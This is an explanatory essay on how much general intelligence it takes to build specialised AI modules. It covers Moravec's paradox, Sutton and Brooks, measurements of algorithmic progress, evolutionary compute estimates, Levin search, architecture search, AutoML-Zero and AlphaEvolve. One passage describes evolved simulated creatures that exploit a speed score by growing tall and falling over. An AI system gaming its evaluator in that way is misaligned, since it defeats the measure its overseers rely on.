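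The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that there is a pattern to explain. His *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) points out that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright a picture is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. AI researchers find both kinds uninteresting, so they mostly discuss tasks that fit the paradox. This is a good objection to the popular version, in which anything hard for people is easy for machines. It is a weaker objection to Moravec's narrower claim about perception and movement, because it doesn't explain why vision took so much longer than chess.

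Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, adds a condition to the evolutionary explanation. Basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore expects a skill to be hard to engineer only if it is old and natural selection strongly rewarded doing it better. Plentiful training data can make up for worse algorithms, which helps explain why fluent chatbots arrived before household robots. OpenAI, for instance, had well over a thousand times as many hours of speech for Whisper as the developers of π0.5 had of mobile robots in homes.

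Erdil also suggests that the paradox is surprising because people judge a skill's difficulty by how much better the best performers are than everyone else, and people differ greatly at chess but very little at walking.

Erdil calls this account speculative, and it has several adjustable factors, so it could explain almost any order after the fact. But Erdil also used it to predict that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics before plumbing or surgery, and progress since then has gone in that direction.

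### Waiting for faster computers

Moravec (1998) also had a simpler explanation for slow progress, arguing in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI improves about as fast as the computers available to researchers. According to Moravec's *The big freeze*, a typical AI program had about one MIPS (a million instructions per second) in 1960 and still had about one in 1990. Computers became much cheaper, but funding fell and laboratories bought more of them instead of faster ones. In an extract from the same book, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he estimated that matching the human retina alone would take 1,000 MIPS.

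AlexNet shows how much computing power mattered. Its training took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. At one operation per instruction, a one-MIPS computer would have needed 4.7 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 15,000 years, so a researcher in 1975 who had the complete design could not have trained the network.

The economist Robin Hanson was not convinced that hardware determined how fast AI progressed. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), he asked whether, if it did, funders should dismiss most researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. Moravec replied that AI groups could rarely afford supercomputers, and that the special machines they did get were disappointing. He had spent a sabbatical trying to run a robot program on one with 4,096 processors, but never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, compared with the 20 MIPS of his desktop computer.

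Hanson also objected that Moravec had chosen favourable examples: chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought a lack of computing power limited progress there, and had worked instead on problems that seemed to need more knowledge. This is a serious objection to a claim about AI in general, but it supports Moravec on vision and speech, because even researchers who disagreed with him about the rest of AI thought computing power was the obstacle in those fields.

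### The Bitter Lesson and Brooks's reply

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a broader conclusion from the same history. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, bases it on four observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run the improvement levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back progress.
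4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which uses more computing power through search and learning.

Sutton thinks this happens because researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed. It nearly is during a single project, so adding knowledge is the best way to improve a system. A few years later, computers are much faster, and a general method that can use the extra power overtakes the hand-built one.

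The first two observations fit the early work on vision at MIT, where rules about corners and edges helped with blocks. The third fits SIFT, which was replaced by learned features. The fourth is broadly true, but Sutton simplifies the history of speech recognition. He says statistical methods won ARPA's 1970s competition. But Harpy, the system that met ARPA's targets, relied on a grammar and pronunciations written by people, and even the later statistical recognisers kept a pronunciation dictionary for decades.

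The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson*, which argues that the successes needed just as much human ingenuity, applied in different places. People designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture. People also choose the network for each problem, decide how to train it, and collect and label the examples. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" not to count this work.

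One of Brooks's examples is a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, but the network had not learned to recognise a surface's colour under different lighting. An engineer could build that ability in or collect enough labelled pictures to teach it, and Brooks counts both as putting in knowledge. He also objects to the cost. Only large companies could afford the biggest training runs, chips were improving more slowly, and engineers were having to design special chips for particular kinds of network.

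Later work has weakened one of these points. Transformers, a type of network first developed for language, have much less built-in knowledge of pictures than convolutional networks, yet they do very well on ImageNet with enough data and computing power. Brooks is still right at small scale: Andrej Karpathy found in 2022 that a miniature transformer performed poorly when he gave it only the computing power of LeCun's 1989 digit reader. Built-in knowledge of images therefore became much less important as computers got faster.

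Sutton's and Brooks's views lead to different predictions about how much design a module needs. If Sutton is right, the design work specific to each task should shrink as computers improve, until the designer supplies little more than a general learning method, a goal and some data. Brooks would expect the work to move to data sets, network structures and chips without shrinking much overall.

The histories support Sutton's view of how much work each additional module takes, since the methods behind the Viola–Jones face detector and ANYmal's controller needed fairly little new design for a new task. But somebody first had to invent those methods and build tools such as the simulator, which supports Brooks's view of the total work. Reusing these methods and tools makes a designer's job much easier.

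In AI100's 2021 report *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, a Stanford panel took a middle position, expecting the best results from combining general methods with specialised ones. It cited transformers for language and convolutional networks for vision as examples of choosing the right structure for the job. The panel also suggested that deep learning's dominance might be ending, but deep learning remains dominant, and transformers have since spread to vision.

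### Measuring the contribution of algorithms

Several researchers have tried to measure how much progress came from better methods and how much from faster machines. The best-known figures come from a 2010 report by the US President's science advisers, which Sotala quotes. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at solving a test problem in production planning. Better hardware made them about 1,000 times faster and better algorithms about 43,000 times, or roughly 10 doublings from hardware and 15 from algorithms.

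But this was one problem, and people may have remembered it because the improvement was so large. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) gives a reason to suspect this. In contests for programs that solve logic problems, speed improved by only 5 to 15 per cent a year, but progress looked much faster when researchers picked the problems afterwards.

Grace examined six areas, including chess, Go, factoring large numbers and machine learning. For most of them, Grace estimated the gains from algorithms by subtracting the improvement that faster hardware would explain from the total, so any hardware gains missed by the estimate are counted as gains from algorithms. The gains from algorithms were estimated to be 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware. Grace also warns that easily measured abilities probably improve faster than others. For instance, a speech recogniser's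 accuracy in one setting is easier to measure than the range of settings in which it works well.

A cleaner method is to run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. Thorsten Koch and colleagues did this for two kinds of optimisation problem, using software from 2001 to 2020. They found that hardware had become about 20 times faster, and that the algorithms had improved by a factor of about 9 for one kind of problem and 50 for the other. But *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021), a survey of 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers, found that about half of all families of algorithms had improved little or not at all.

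**Vision.** Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, studied the ImageNet results of more than a hundred networks. They fitted a formula that predicts a network's accuracy from its computing power, its number of training images and its year, using the year as a proxy for the quality of its algorithms. They then had to estimate how much each factor contributed to progress, which is difficult because each factor makes the others more effective.

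Suppose an old network gets 60 per cent of pictures right (these figures are invented). A better algorithm alone raises this to 70, more computing power alone raises it to 65, and both together raise it to 85. If the algorithm comes first, it adds 10 points and the computing power adds 15. If the computing power comes first, it adds 5 and the algorithm adds 20. Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order. Here the algorithm gets 15 of the 25 points and the computing power gets 10.

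| Improvement from AlexNet to | Algorithms | Computing power | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| ViT-e, a transformer | 42% | 44% | 15% |

Algorithms mattered more in the early years and computing power more in the later ones. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that every nine months, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy, though the true figure could be from 4 to 25 months. Their formula counts anything that improved over time as algorithmic progress, including better software libraries. It also starts with AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet's labelled pictures, so the data column leaves out the work of collecting those pictures, which made AlexNet possible.

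Karpathy's experiment with the 1989 digit reader suggests that designers in the 1980s lacked ideas as well as computing power. When he added modern techniques to the network, without extra data or computing power, its error rate fell by more than half. Narayanan is right, though, that the designers already had the main principles of deep learning.

Recent work on language models suggests that the division between ideas and computing power is partly artificial. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two each, and together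 they reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

The researchers then compared transformers with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extended this trend to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated that switching to early transformers cut the computing power needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more text cut it by a further factor of 3.7. Measured in doublings, these two changes made up 88 per cent of the total 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could account for.

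The factor of 352 is uncertain because it comes from models with at most 29 million parameters and assumes that the trend continues over an enormous range. But the finding that some ideas help little until computers are fast probably applies beyond language. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found the same difference between transformers and LSTMs in speech models. The finding may also help explain why neural networks looked unpromising for speech around 1990, when even a good idea could give a mediocre result on the available computers.

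Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effects of better model design and better training text between 2019 and 2025, and found that the text accounted for most of the progress. They warn that it would be naive to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered. Part of the gain from data also came from ideas, such as training a program to predict which web pages would make a model better. Epoch AI cautions in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that estimates of software progress can change by close to a factor of ten when some of their assumptions are changed.

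None of these methods shows exactly how much ideas, computing power and data each contributed to progress in vision, speech or movement, but they do rule out the simplest answers. Better ideas and faster computers each made a large difference in most of the areas researchers measured.

### How many researcher-years did vision take?

Grace wanted to know how much improvement one year of an intelligent person's time produces, but found effort much harder to measure than results. A rough calculation for computer vision, from Roberts's thesis in 1963 to the ImageNet result of 2015, can show the scale of the effort. It starts from the number of papers at CVPR, the field's main annual conference, which began in 1983. Every input is an assumption, and the paper counts are round guesses.

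| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| CVPR papers, 1983–1999, at 100 a year | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| CVPR papers, 2000–2009, at 300 a year | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| CVPR papers, 2010–2015, at 500 a year | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Vision papers everywhere for each CVPR paper | 3 | 10 |
| Researcher-years of work per paper | 0.5 | 2 |
| Researchers at work in each of the 20 years before 1983 | 50 | 200 |

The low case gives 7,700 × 3 × 0.5 = 11,550 researcher-years, plus 1,000 for the years before 1983. The high case gives 7,700 × 10 × 2 = 154,000, plus 4,000. The total is therefore about 13,000 to 160,000 researcher-years, or about 300 to 4,000 working lives of 40 years each.

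The high figure is probably too high. It implies that 2,000 researchers worked on vision alone in 1998, while Moravec, in a simple model of AI progress he wrote that year, assumed 1,000 in the whole of AI. His figure was only a round number, however. The calculation also leaves out unpublished work in companies, the people who labelled the pictures and everyone who improved the chips, which would all raise the total.

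The total also includes much work that contributed nothing to the systems of 2015. Many vision researchers studied other problems, such as measuring the shape of a room, and others followed methods that the field later dropped. More than three quarters of the assumed papers date from after 1999, by which time convolutional networks were already reading cheques. A designer who knew which methods would work could have spent far less effort than the field did.

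### Years, researcher-years and computing cost

How much effort a problem seems to have taken can depend heavily on whether it is measured in elapsed years, researcher-years or computing. Naming objects in photographs took 52 years and many thousands of researcher-years, but AlexNet's final training run took less than a week. That figure leaves out all the failed attempts. It also depends on the method, since by 2019, better algorithms had cut the computing needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44.

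Moravec's model shows how much these measures can differ. He supposed that human-level AI needed a certain speed of computer, and that the price of computing halved every year. With 1,000 researchers on ordinary workstations, the machines would be fast enough in year 20, after 20,000 researcher-years. If funders kept only ten researchers and gave them supercomputers, the machines would be fast enough in year 14, after only 140 researcher-years. Moravec did not think ten people could do it, because progress depends on many people trying things and a few of them being lucky. Hanson added that if large teams worked as efficiently as small ones, the best plan would be to stop research until the day the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people. The project would take just as many years, but nobody would work on it for most of that time.

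Years spent waiting for hardware are weak evidence of how intelligent a designer has to be, because even a brilliant designer could not have trained AlexNet on a one-MIPS computer.

The brilliant designer might, however, have found a method that needed less computing. With the algorithms of 2019, the 15,000 years of training would have fallen to about 340 years, or to about three and a half on a supercomputer a hundred times as fast. That is almost practical, but the designer would still have needed over a million labelled digital photographs, decades before the web made them easy to collect. The designer would also have had to recognise the right method without being able to test it at full scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea that works well only at large scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers with slow computers may try the right method and give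 it up.

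## Can a module be produced with no general intelligence at all?

Animals could see and walk hundreds of millions of years before any of them could reason about optics or mechanics. Evolution therefore produced modules for sight and walking without general intelligence, though the process took an enormous number of animals. Computer programs now search for designs in days or weeks, but people set up these searches and may have supplied most of the intelligence themselves.

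### How much work did evolution do?

In 1994 the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated how long an eye takes to evolve. They started with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells, with a transparent layer above and dark pigment below. They worked out a series of small changes that would bend the patch into a cup, narrow the cup's opening and form a lens. Every change had to sharpen the image. The series took 1,829 steps, each altering a length, a width or the density of a protein by 1 per cent.

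To convert steps into generations, they assumed weak selection, with an intensity of 0.01. They also assumed that half of the variation in a feature was inherited and that the feature varied by about 1 per cent between individuals. Multiplying these values gives 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or a change of 0.005 per cent per generation. The 1,829 steps of 1 per cent multiply to a factor of 1.01¹⁸²⁹, or about 80 million. At 0.005 per cent per generation, a change that large takes about 364,000 generations, which is 364,000 years for a small animal that breeds once a year.

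*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that Nilsson and Pelger's work, often called a simulation, was a theoretical model. They calculated the length of an evolutionary path and did not simulate a population of animals. They assumed that light-sensitive cells already existed and that useful variation was always available. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* describes a tool for varying the model's assumptions, and its preliminary results support the original estimate of 364,000 generations. That estimate covers only the eye's geometry and leaves out the nerves that a vision module also needs to interpret the image.

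Estimates that cover nervous systems, and so include motor control, measure computation instead of generations. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, put the number of neurons in all living animals at about 10²⁵. A very simple model of one neuron needs about 1,000 arithmetic operations per second. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would need to perform 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom's range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on how detailed the neuron model is.

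The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in 2020, which *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) breaks down. Cotra assumed 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, 10²¹ animals alive at any time and 10⁴ operations a second for the average animal, about as many as a nematode worm performs. Multiplying these gives 10⁴¹ operations, about 2 × 10²³ times as many as AlexNet's training took.

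These figures are very uncertain. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, doubts how Cotra reached the total. Sempere and other critics worry that it counts only the animals' brains and not the world they lived in. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate how much computation it would take to simulate that world, and made little progress. One critic estimates that simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take 10⁶⁰ operations. Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bound is much lower, at about 2 × 10⁴⁰, and assumes that all the energy the Earth received from the Sun became computation as efficiently as in a human body. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the computing power available for AI has grown faster than Cotra expected, but all of these totals are still far out of reach.

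The totals are much too high for a single module because they include every brain that ever existed, and only part of that activity had anything to do with improving sight or walking. Evolution was also wasteful. It kept producing the same lethal mutations, and much of its selection went into contests between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom think an engineer who ran an evolutionary search on a computer could avoid such waste, but they can't say whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The saving would come from the engineer's understanding of the problem, and therefore from general intelligence.

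### Would evolution succeed again?

If evolution had failed to produce people, nobody would be here to ask how hard it was. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, every civilisation would find that such intelligence had evolved on its own planet. The same applies to anything human ancestors needed along the way, such as neurons.

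The problem is less serious for modules that evolved outside the human line. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which bats and dolphins use to find prey. Suppose the theory that echolocation evolves on every Earth-like planet initially seems as likely as the theory that it evolves on only 1 per cent of them. People could exist without bats, so their existence doesn't favour either theory. Finding echolocation on Earth therefore makes the first theory 100 times as likely as the second.

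Eyes also evolved separately in many kinds of animal. The eyes of people, octopuses and fruit flies are built very differently, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, which a common ancestor already had. This repeated evolution suggests that the later steps are fairly easy once an animal has those ingredients, but it gives little evidence of how likely the ingredients were to evolve in the first place.

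Some philosophers instead hold that a person's own existence is evidence for theories in which many observers exist. By that rule, the evolution of intelligence is very unlikely to be extremely rare. Shulman and Bostrom consider the choice between the two ways of reasoning unsettled. Either way, their warning applies more to human-level intelligence, which has evolved only once, than to specialised modules such as echolocation.

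### Did evolution build modules or a learner?

Scientists disagree about what evolution designed. Tooby (2015) argued in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* that natural selection filled the brain with many separate programs, which he called "idiot savants", for subjects such as spatial relations, contagion and emotional expressions. His "iron law" is that whatever makes a program clever about one subject makes it stupid about others, so there can be no master algorithm for general intelligence.

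*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* defends nearly the opposite view, in which evolution supplied a general learning mechanism, some rough wiring and a few simple circuits, and specialised modules then form in each brain through experience. One argument for this is that genes hold too little information to describe finished modules. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can store about 6 billion bits, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections, or roughly 17,000 for every bit.

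The best-known experimental evidence is from 2000, when Sharma and colleagues reported rerouting nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That area developed cells that responded to edges at particular angles, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as usual. Similarly, some blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes process the echoes in areas that normally handle sight.

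The ferret experiment is hard to reconcile with a hearing module that genes specify in detail. But experience does not build everything. Hubel and Wiesel found in 1963 that kittens with no experience of seeing already had some cells that responded to edges at particular angles. A foal can walk within hours of birth, too soon to have learned much by practice. The argument from the size of the genome is also weaker than it looks, because a short rule can specify very many connections if they follow a pattern.

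The disagreement matters because a mechanism that can learn almost any task is close to being general intelligence. If animals' vision comes from such a mechanism, evolution produced the mechanism without general intelligence, but something close to general intelligence produced the vision module. Movement in newborn foals, and in insects that can fly soon after leaving the pupa, is a clearer case of a module that needed no general intelligence at any stage.

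### Trying every program

Computer science has a more exact answer to whether blind search can produce a module. In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described a method, now called universal search, that finds a solution to any problem whose answers a program can check. It works like this:

1. Write every possible program as a string of 0s and 1s, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another.
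2. Run all the programs side by side, giving a program of *L* bits a share of 1/2ᴸ of the computing time. Each extra bit halves the share, so the shares never add up to more than the whole.
3. Whenever a program produces an answer, test it with the evaluator.
4. Stop at the first answer that passes.

If the right program is *L* bits long and takes time *t* to produce and test its answer, the search finds it in at most about 2ᴸ × *t*. Suppose *t* is a thousandth of a second.

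| Length of the program | 2ᴸ | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 300 bits | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ | about 6 × 10⁷⁹ years |

The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. If every atom in the observable universe were a computer, together they could finish the 300-bit search in about eight months. But a 300-bit program is tiny, containing about as much information as 38 typed characters. Even the imaginary 1,000-bit digit recogniser used earlier to explain Chollet's measure would be far beyond any such search.

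So general intelligence is unnecessary in principle, but doing without it would take far too long. The calculation also gives a way to measure a designer's contribution, since each correct bit the designer supplies halves the search time. A designer who knows 280 of the 300 bits leaves only 20 to find, which takes 17 minutes. The bits might come from a rule about speech sounds, or from a programming language with a ready-made command for comparing neighbouring pixels, which makes a vision program shorter.

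Levin's method needs so much computation partly because its evaluator only passes or fails an answer. Suppose a panel of 300 switches has one correct setting, and a light comes on only when all 300 are right. Finding the setting could take 2³⁰⁰ attempts. If a display also shows how many switches are right, you can flip one at a time and keep each change that raises the number, which takes at most 301 tests. Evolution and the training of neural networks both use partial success in this way. The eye in Nilsson and Pelger's model could evolve in 364,000 generations only because each small change made the image sharper.

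### The no-free-lunch theorems

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no search method is good at every possible problem. Their no-free-lunch theorems concern searches that look for high-scoring designs and never test the same design twice. All such searches do equally well when their performance is averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to designs.

Suppose, for example, that there are three designs, A, B and C, and each either works or fails, which gives eight possible combinations. One search tests A and then B. Another tests A, then B if A worked or C if A failed. The first search finds no working design when A and B both fail, and the second finds none when A and C both fail. Each of these happens in two of the eight combinations, so both searches succeed in six. Using A's result to choose the next design doesn't help, because across all eight combinations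 that result is unrelated to whether B or C works.

Real problems have patterns. A slightly sharper eye is usually slightly more useful, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness. Most of the scorings that Wolpert and Macready averaged over have no pattern, and nobody wants a module for those. Their result therefore does not rule out a method that works well on nearly every problem people care about. It also gives only limited support to Tooby's iron law, because one program could do better than another on every real task and worse only on patternless ones.

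The theorems imply that a search can beat guessing only if it suits its problem. In a 2002 book, William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, used them to argue that evolution could not have produced complex organisms without an intelligent source of information. Wolpert replied that Dembski's argument was too vague to count as mathematics. A search can also suit its problem for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Animals live in a physical world where small changes usually have small effects, and this alone makes a search by small changes much better than guessing.

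The results of Levin and of Wolpert and Macready suggest that intelligence reduces the computation a search needs by supplying information about the problem. It can narrow the set of candidates, decide which to try next or improve the test. Engineers working on automated design have done all three.

### Searching for network designs

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google published the best-known early example, called neural architecture search, in 2017. They wanted a program to design a network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. Their search repeated four steps:

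1. A neural network called the controller wrote a description of a candidate, listing the size and number of filters in each layer and which earlier layers fed into it.
2. Another program built the candidate and trained it on labelled photographs.
3. The evaluator measured the candidate's accuracy on photographs held back from training.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the controller to make descriptions like the successful ones more likely.

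The search trained 12,800 candidates on 800 graphics processors over 28 days, which would have taken one processor about 61 years. After Zoph and Le added filters to the winning design, it got 3.65 per cent of the test pictures wrong, slightly fewer than the 3.74 per cent for the best comparable network designed by people.

People had supplied nearly all of the ideas in Zoph and Le's search. The candidates were all convolutional networks, a type developed over decades by Fukushima, LeCun and others. The controller chose from short lists, such as four filter heights, four filter widths and four numbers of filters. Zoph and Le also chose the training method, and other people had labelled the photographs.

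Even short lists allow a huge number of designs. Those three choices alone give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 options per layer, so a 15-layer network has 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, possible designs. The search succeeded with 12,800 trials, so either good designs were common in the search space or the controller learned very quickly from the scores.

Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar of Carnegie Mellon University found evidence for the second explanation in 2019. They chose designs at random from a newer search space for the same photographs and, as a shortcut, let candidates share trained connections. The resulting networks averaged an error rate of 2.85 per cent, compared with 2.76 per cent for DARTS, a leading search method. On a language task, random choice did slightly better than DARTS. Random choice uses no knowledge of vision or language, so most of the useful knowledge must have been in the search space, the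 training method and the data.

### Searching for learning algorithms

Esteban Real, Le and two colleagues at Google tried to supply much less. Their 2020 system, AutoML-Zero, had no ready-made layers or backpropagation. It searched for a complete learning program built from 65 basic mathematical operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying two lists of numbers. Each program had three parts: one to set up its memory, one to predict an example's label and one to learn from the correct label.

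The search began with empty programs. It repeatedly picked a few programs at random, copied the best one with one random change and discarded the oldest program in the population. The evaluator tested each program on small tasks, such as distinguishing two of CIFAR-10's categories in shrunken pictures. Over about a trillion candidates, the search rediscovered linear models, then a two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation, and then refinements such as adding noise to the input. On two-category tasks with full-size pictures, its best program was right 84.1 per cent of the time, compared with 82.2 per cent for a standard two-layer network designed by people.

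Real and colleagues estimated that even for a trivial task, as few as one candidate in 10¹² might work. Random choice, which had nearly matched the best methods of neural architecture search, was hopeless in this space. With fewer human ideas in the search space, the search needed far more trials and reached a much simpler result. Two-layer networks were decades old and well below the 2020 state of the art on CIFAR-10.

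Some human ideas remained as well. The division into setting up, predicting and learning describes how machine learning works. The programming language had no loops, which made deep networks impractical to express. People also chose small tasks on which programs could be scored quickly, and then tuned some settings of the programs the search found.

A different group automated the learning rule in reinforcement learning, which determines how a program should change after it receives rewards. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had found a rule that learned only from toy problems but could then train programs to play Atari video games fairly well. The improved version appeared in the journal *Nature* in 2025. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe how it works:

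1. A neural network, the "meta-network", acts as the learning rule. At first its connections are random, so the rule is useless.
2. Hundreds of game-playing programs, called agents, learn with this rule, each in its own game.
3. Another program calculates how small changes to the meta-network would affect the agents' scores.
4. It adjusts the meta-network in the direction that should raise them, and the process repeats.

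The agents also make extra predictions that the researchers gave no meaning, so that the search could find what was useful to predict. In the finished rule, some of these predictions anticipated large rewards a short time ahead.

The first version, Disco57, was learned from 57 Atari games. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), it was best after about 600 million steps of play in each game, or roughly 34 billion in all. The researchers then used it unchanged in unfamiliar games. A second version, Disco103, learned from 103 environments and was stronger. Across several sets of games, the discovered rules beat or came close to the best human-designed rules. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) notes that these successes are all in single-agent tasks. When two agents learn to cooperate, each one's changes alter the problem the other faces, and the rule was not developed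 under those conditions.

This is a stronger result than AutoML-Zero's because the discovered rule competes with the best current methods. But Oh and colleagues gave their search more to start from. They designed the structure of the meta-network and of the agents, and chose games that other people had written and given scoring systems. They also used an older, hand-designed reinforcement-learning method to calculate how to improve the new rule.

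Some of this may be replaceable. *GREMLIN* follows the same procedure with about 225 million steps, less than a hundredth as many. It generates its training environments at random instead of using games that people have written, though somebody still had to decide how to generate them.

### How much did people put in?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) observed that automated search for AI designs "requires human definition of search spaces", citing work by Zoph and colleagues among other examples. He expected this requirement to last for some time. Later searches have also relied on human-defined search spaces, but the definitions have varied considerably.

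| Designer | What the search chose | What people supplied | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, 2017 | Sizes and connections of layers | Convolutional layers, short lists of options, training method | Accuracy on labelled photographs |
| AutoML-Zero, 2020 | A whole learning program | 65 operations, a three-part structure, no loops | Accuracy on small labelled tasks |
| Oh and colleagues, 2025 | A learning rule | Structure of the networks, method for improving the rule | Scores in games |
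| Evolution | Bodies and nervous systems | Nothing | Survival and reproduction |

AutoML-Zero's search space contained very little about pictures, so people can contribute much less when defining a search space than Zoph and Le did. In evolution, chemistry determined which organisms were possible, and nobody defined the search space. Drexler's observation therefore describes engineering practice so far well, but it does not hold for every possible designer. Language models can now propose the candidates too, but people still set limits. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, people fixed the network's structure, the optimiser and the training loop in advance.

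A sceptic could say that these searches only draw on intelligence that people had already put in. Chollet's developer-aware standard, which counts the developer as part of the system, supports this objection for Zoph and Le, since random choice does nearly as well once people have defined a good search space. The objection is less convincing for the learning rule of Oh and colleagues. The researchers did not know which predictions would be useful, and their meta-network began with a random rule. They supplied the search method, but much of the final rule had to come from billions of steps of play.

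The objection can also be raised about the evaluator. People labelled the 60,000 photographs in CIFAR-10, so a search that uses the dataset relies on human vision every time it scores a candidate. Specifying a task through labels is different from designing a module to do it, but a detailed score gives the search much more information than the goal alone. With thousands of labelled examples, each candidate can be partly right, and the search can build on the ones that score better. The display that counted correct switches on the panel of 300 provided nearly all of the help in a similar way.

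The evaluator also depends on people more for some modules than for others. A robot's sensors can detect whether it has fallen over, and a simulator can do the same for a simulated robot. A program can learn a good deal about sound without labels, by predicting the next moment of a recording. But transcribing English means following conventions that people invented, so somebody has to supply examples of correct transcripts or a description of the conventions. The same is true of naming breeds of dog. A search with no human input could produce something like an animal's sight or gait, but it would not favour a program that writes "nine" when somebody says the word.

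Even with a physical goal, people have to make sure that the evaluator measures what they want. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them by how fast they moved. Some grew tall and fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed. This earned a high score, and a person had to recognise that it wasn't walking. Hwangbo and colleagues had the same difficulty with their reward for getting up after a fall. Although more computing power can make up for a poorly chosen search space, at least when few bits are missing, it can't correct a score that rewards the wrong thing, and a stronger search usually finds the flaw sooner.

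## What specialised modules can today's general AI models build?

General language models can now write a program for a specialised task, run it, check its score and rewrite it hundreds of times. On several scientific tasks, the resulting programs beat the best human-written ones. This method works well when a computer can score each attempt quickly. The models have been much less successful at inventing better ways to train AI, or at research where nobody told them how to measure success.

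### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Like AutoML-Zero, it copies good programs, changes them and keeps the improvements, but a language model makes the changes instead of a random process. Most random changes to a program break it. A language model has learned from a lot of code and scientific writing, so the programs it changes usually still run, and its changes often follow a sensible idea.

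*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) divides the system into a generator, which is the language model, and an evaluator, which the user normally supplies. They work together like this:

1. A person describes the problem in words, writes a simple starting program and writes an evaluator that can score any candidate.
2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
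3. The language model proposes a change to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The system adds the best correct programs to its database and returns to step 2.

If the system always built on the current best program, it could get stuck on one early idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system therefore balances high scores against variety, for instance by keeping programs of different lengths or evolving separate populations side by side.

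One of AlphaEvolve's first products was a short formula for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. It ranks the available computers for each job. The choice matters because a computer can run out of processor cores while it still has memory free. Suppose a computer has 10 cores and 10 gigabytes of memory free. A job that needs 8 cores and 2 gigabytes leaves room for one that needs 2 cores and 8 gigabytes, and together they fill the machine. If the second job needs 2 cores and only 1 gigabyte, the other 7 gigabytes can't be used, because no cores are left. Google reports that the formula recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity worldwide. The formula is a narrow module that engineers can read and check.

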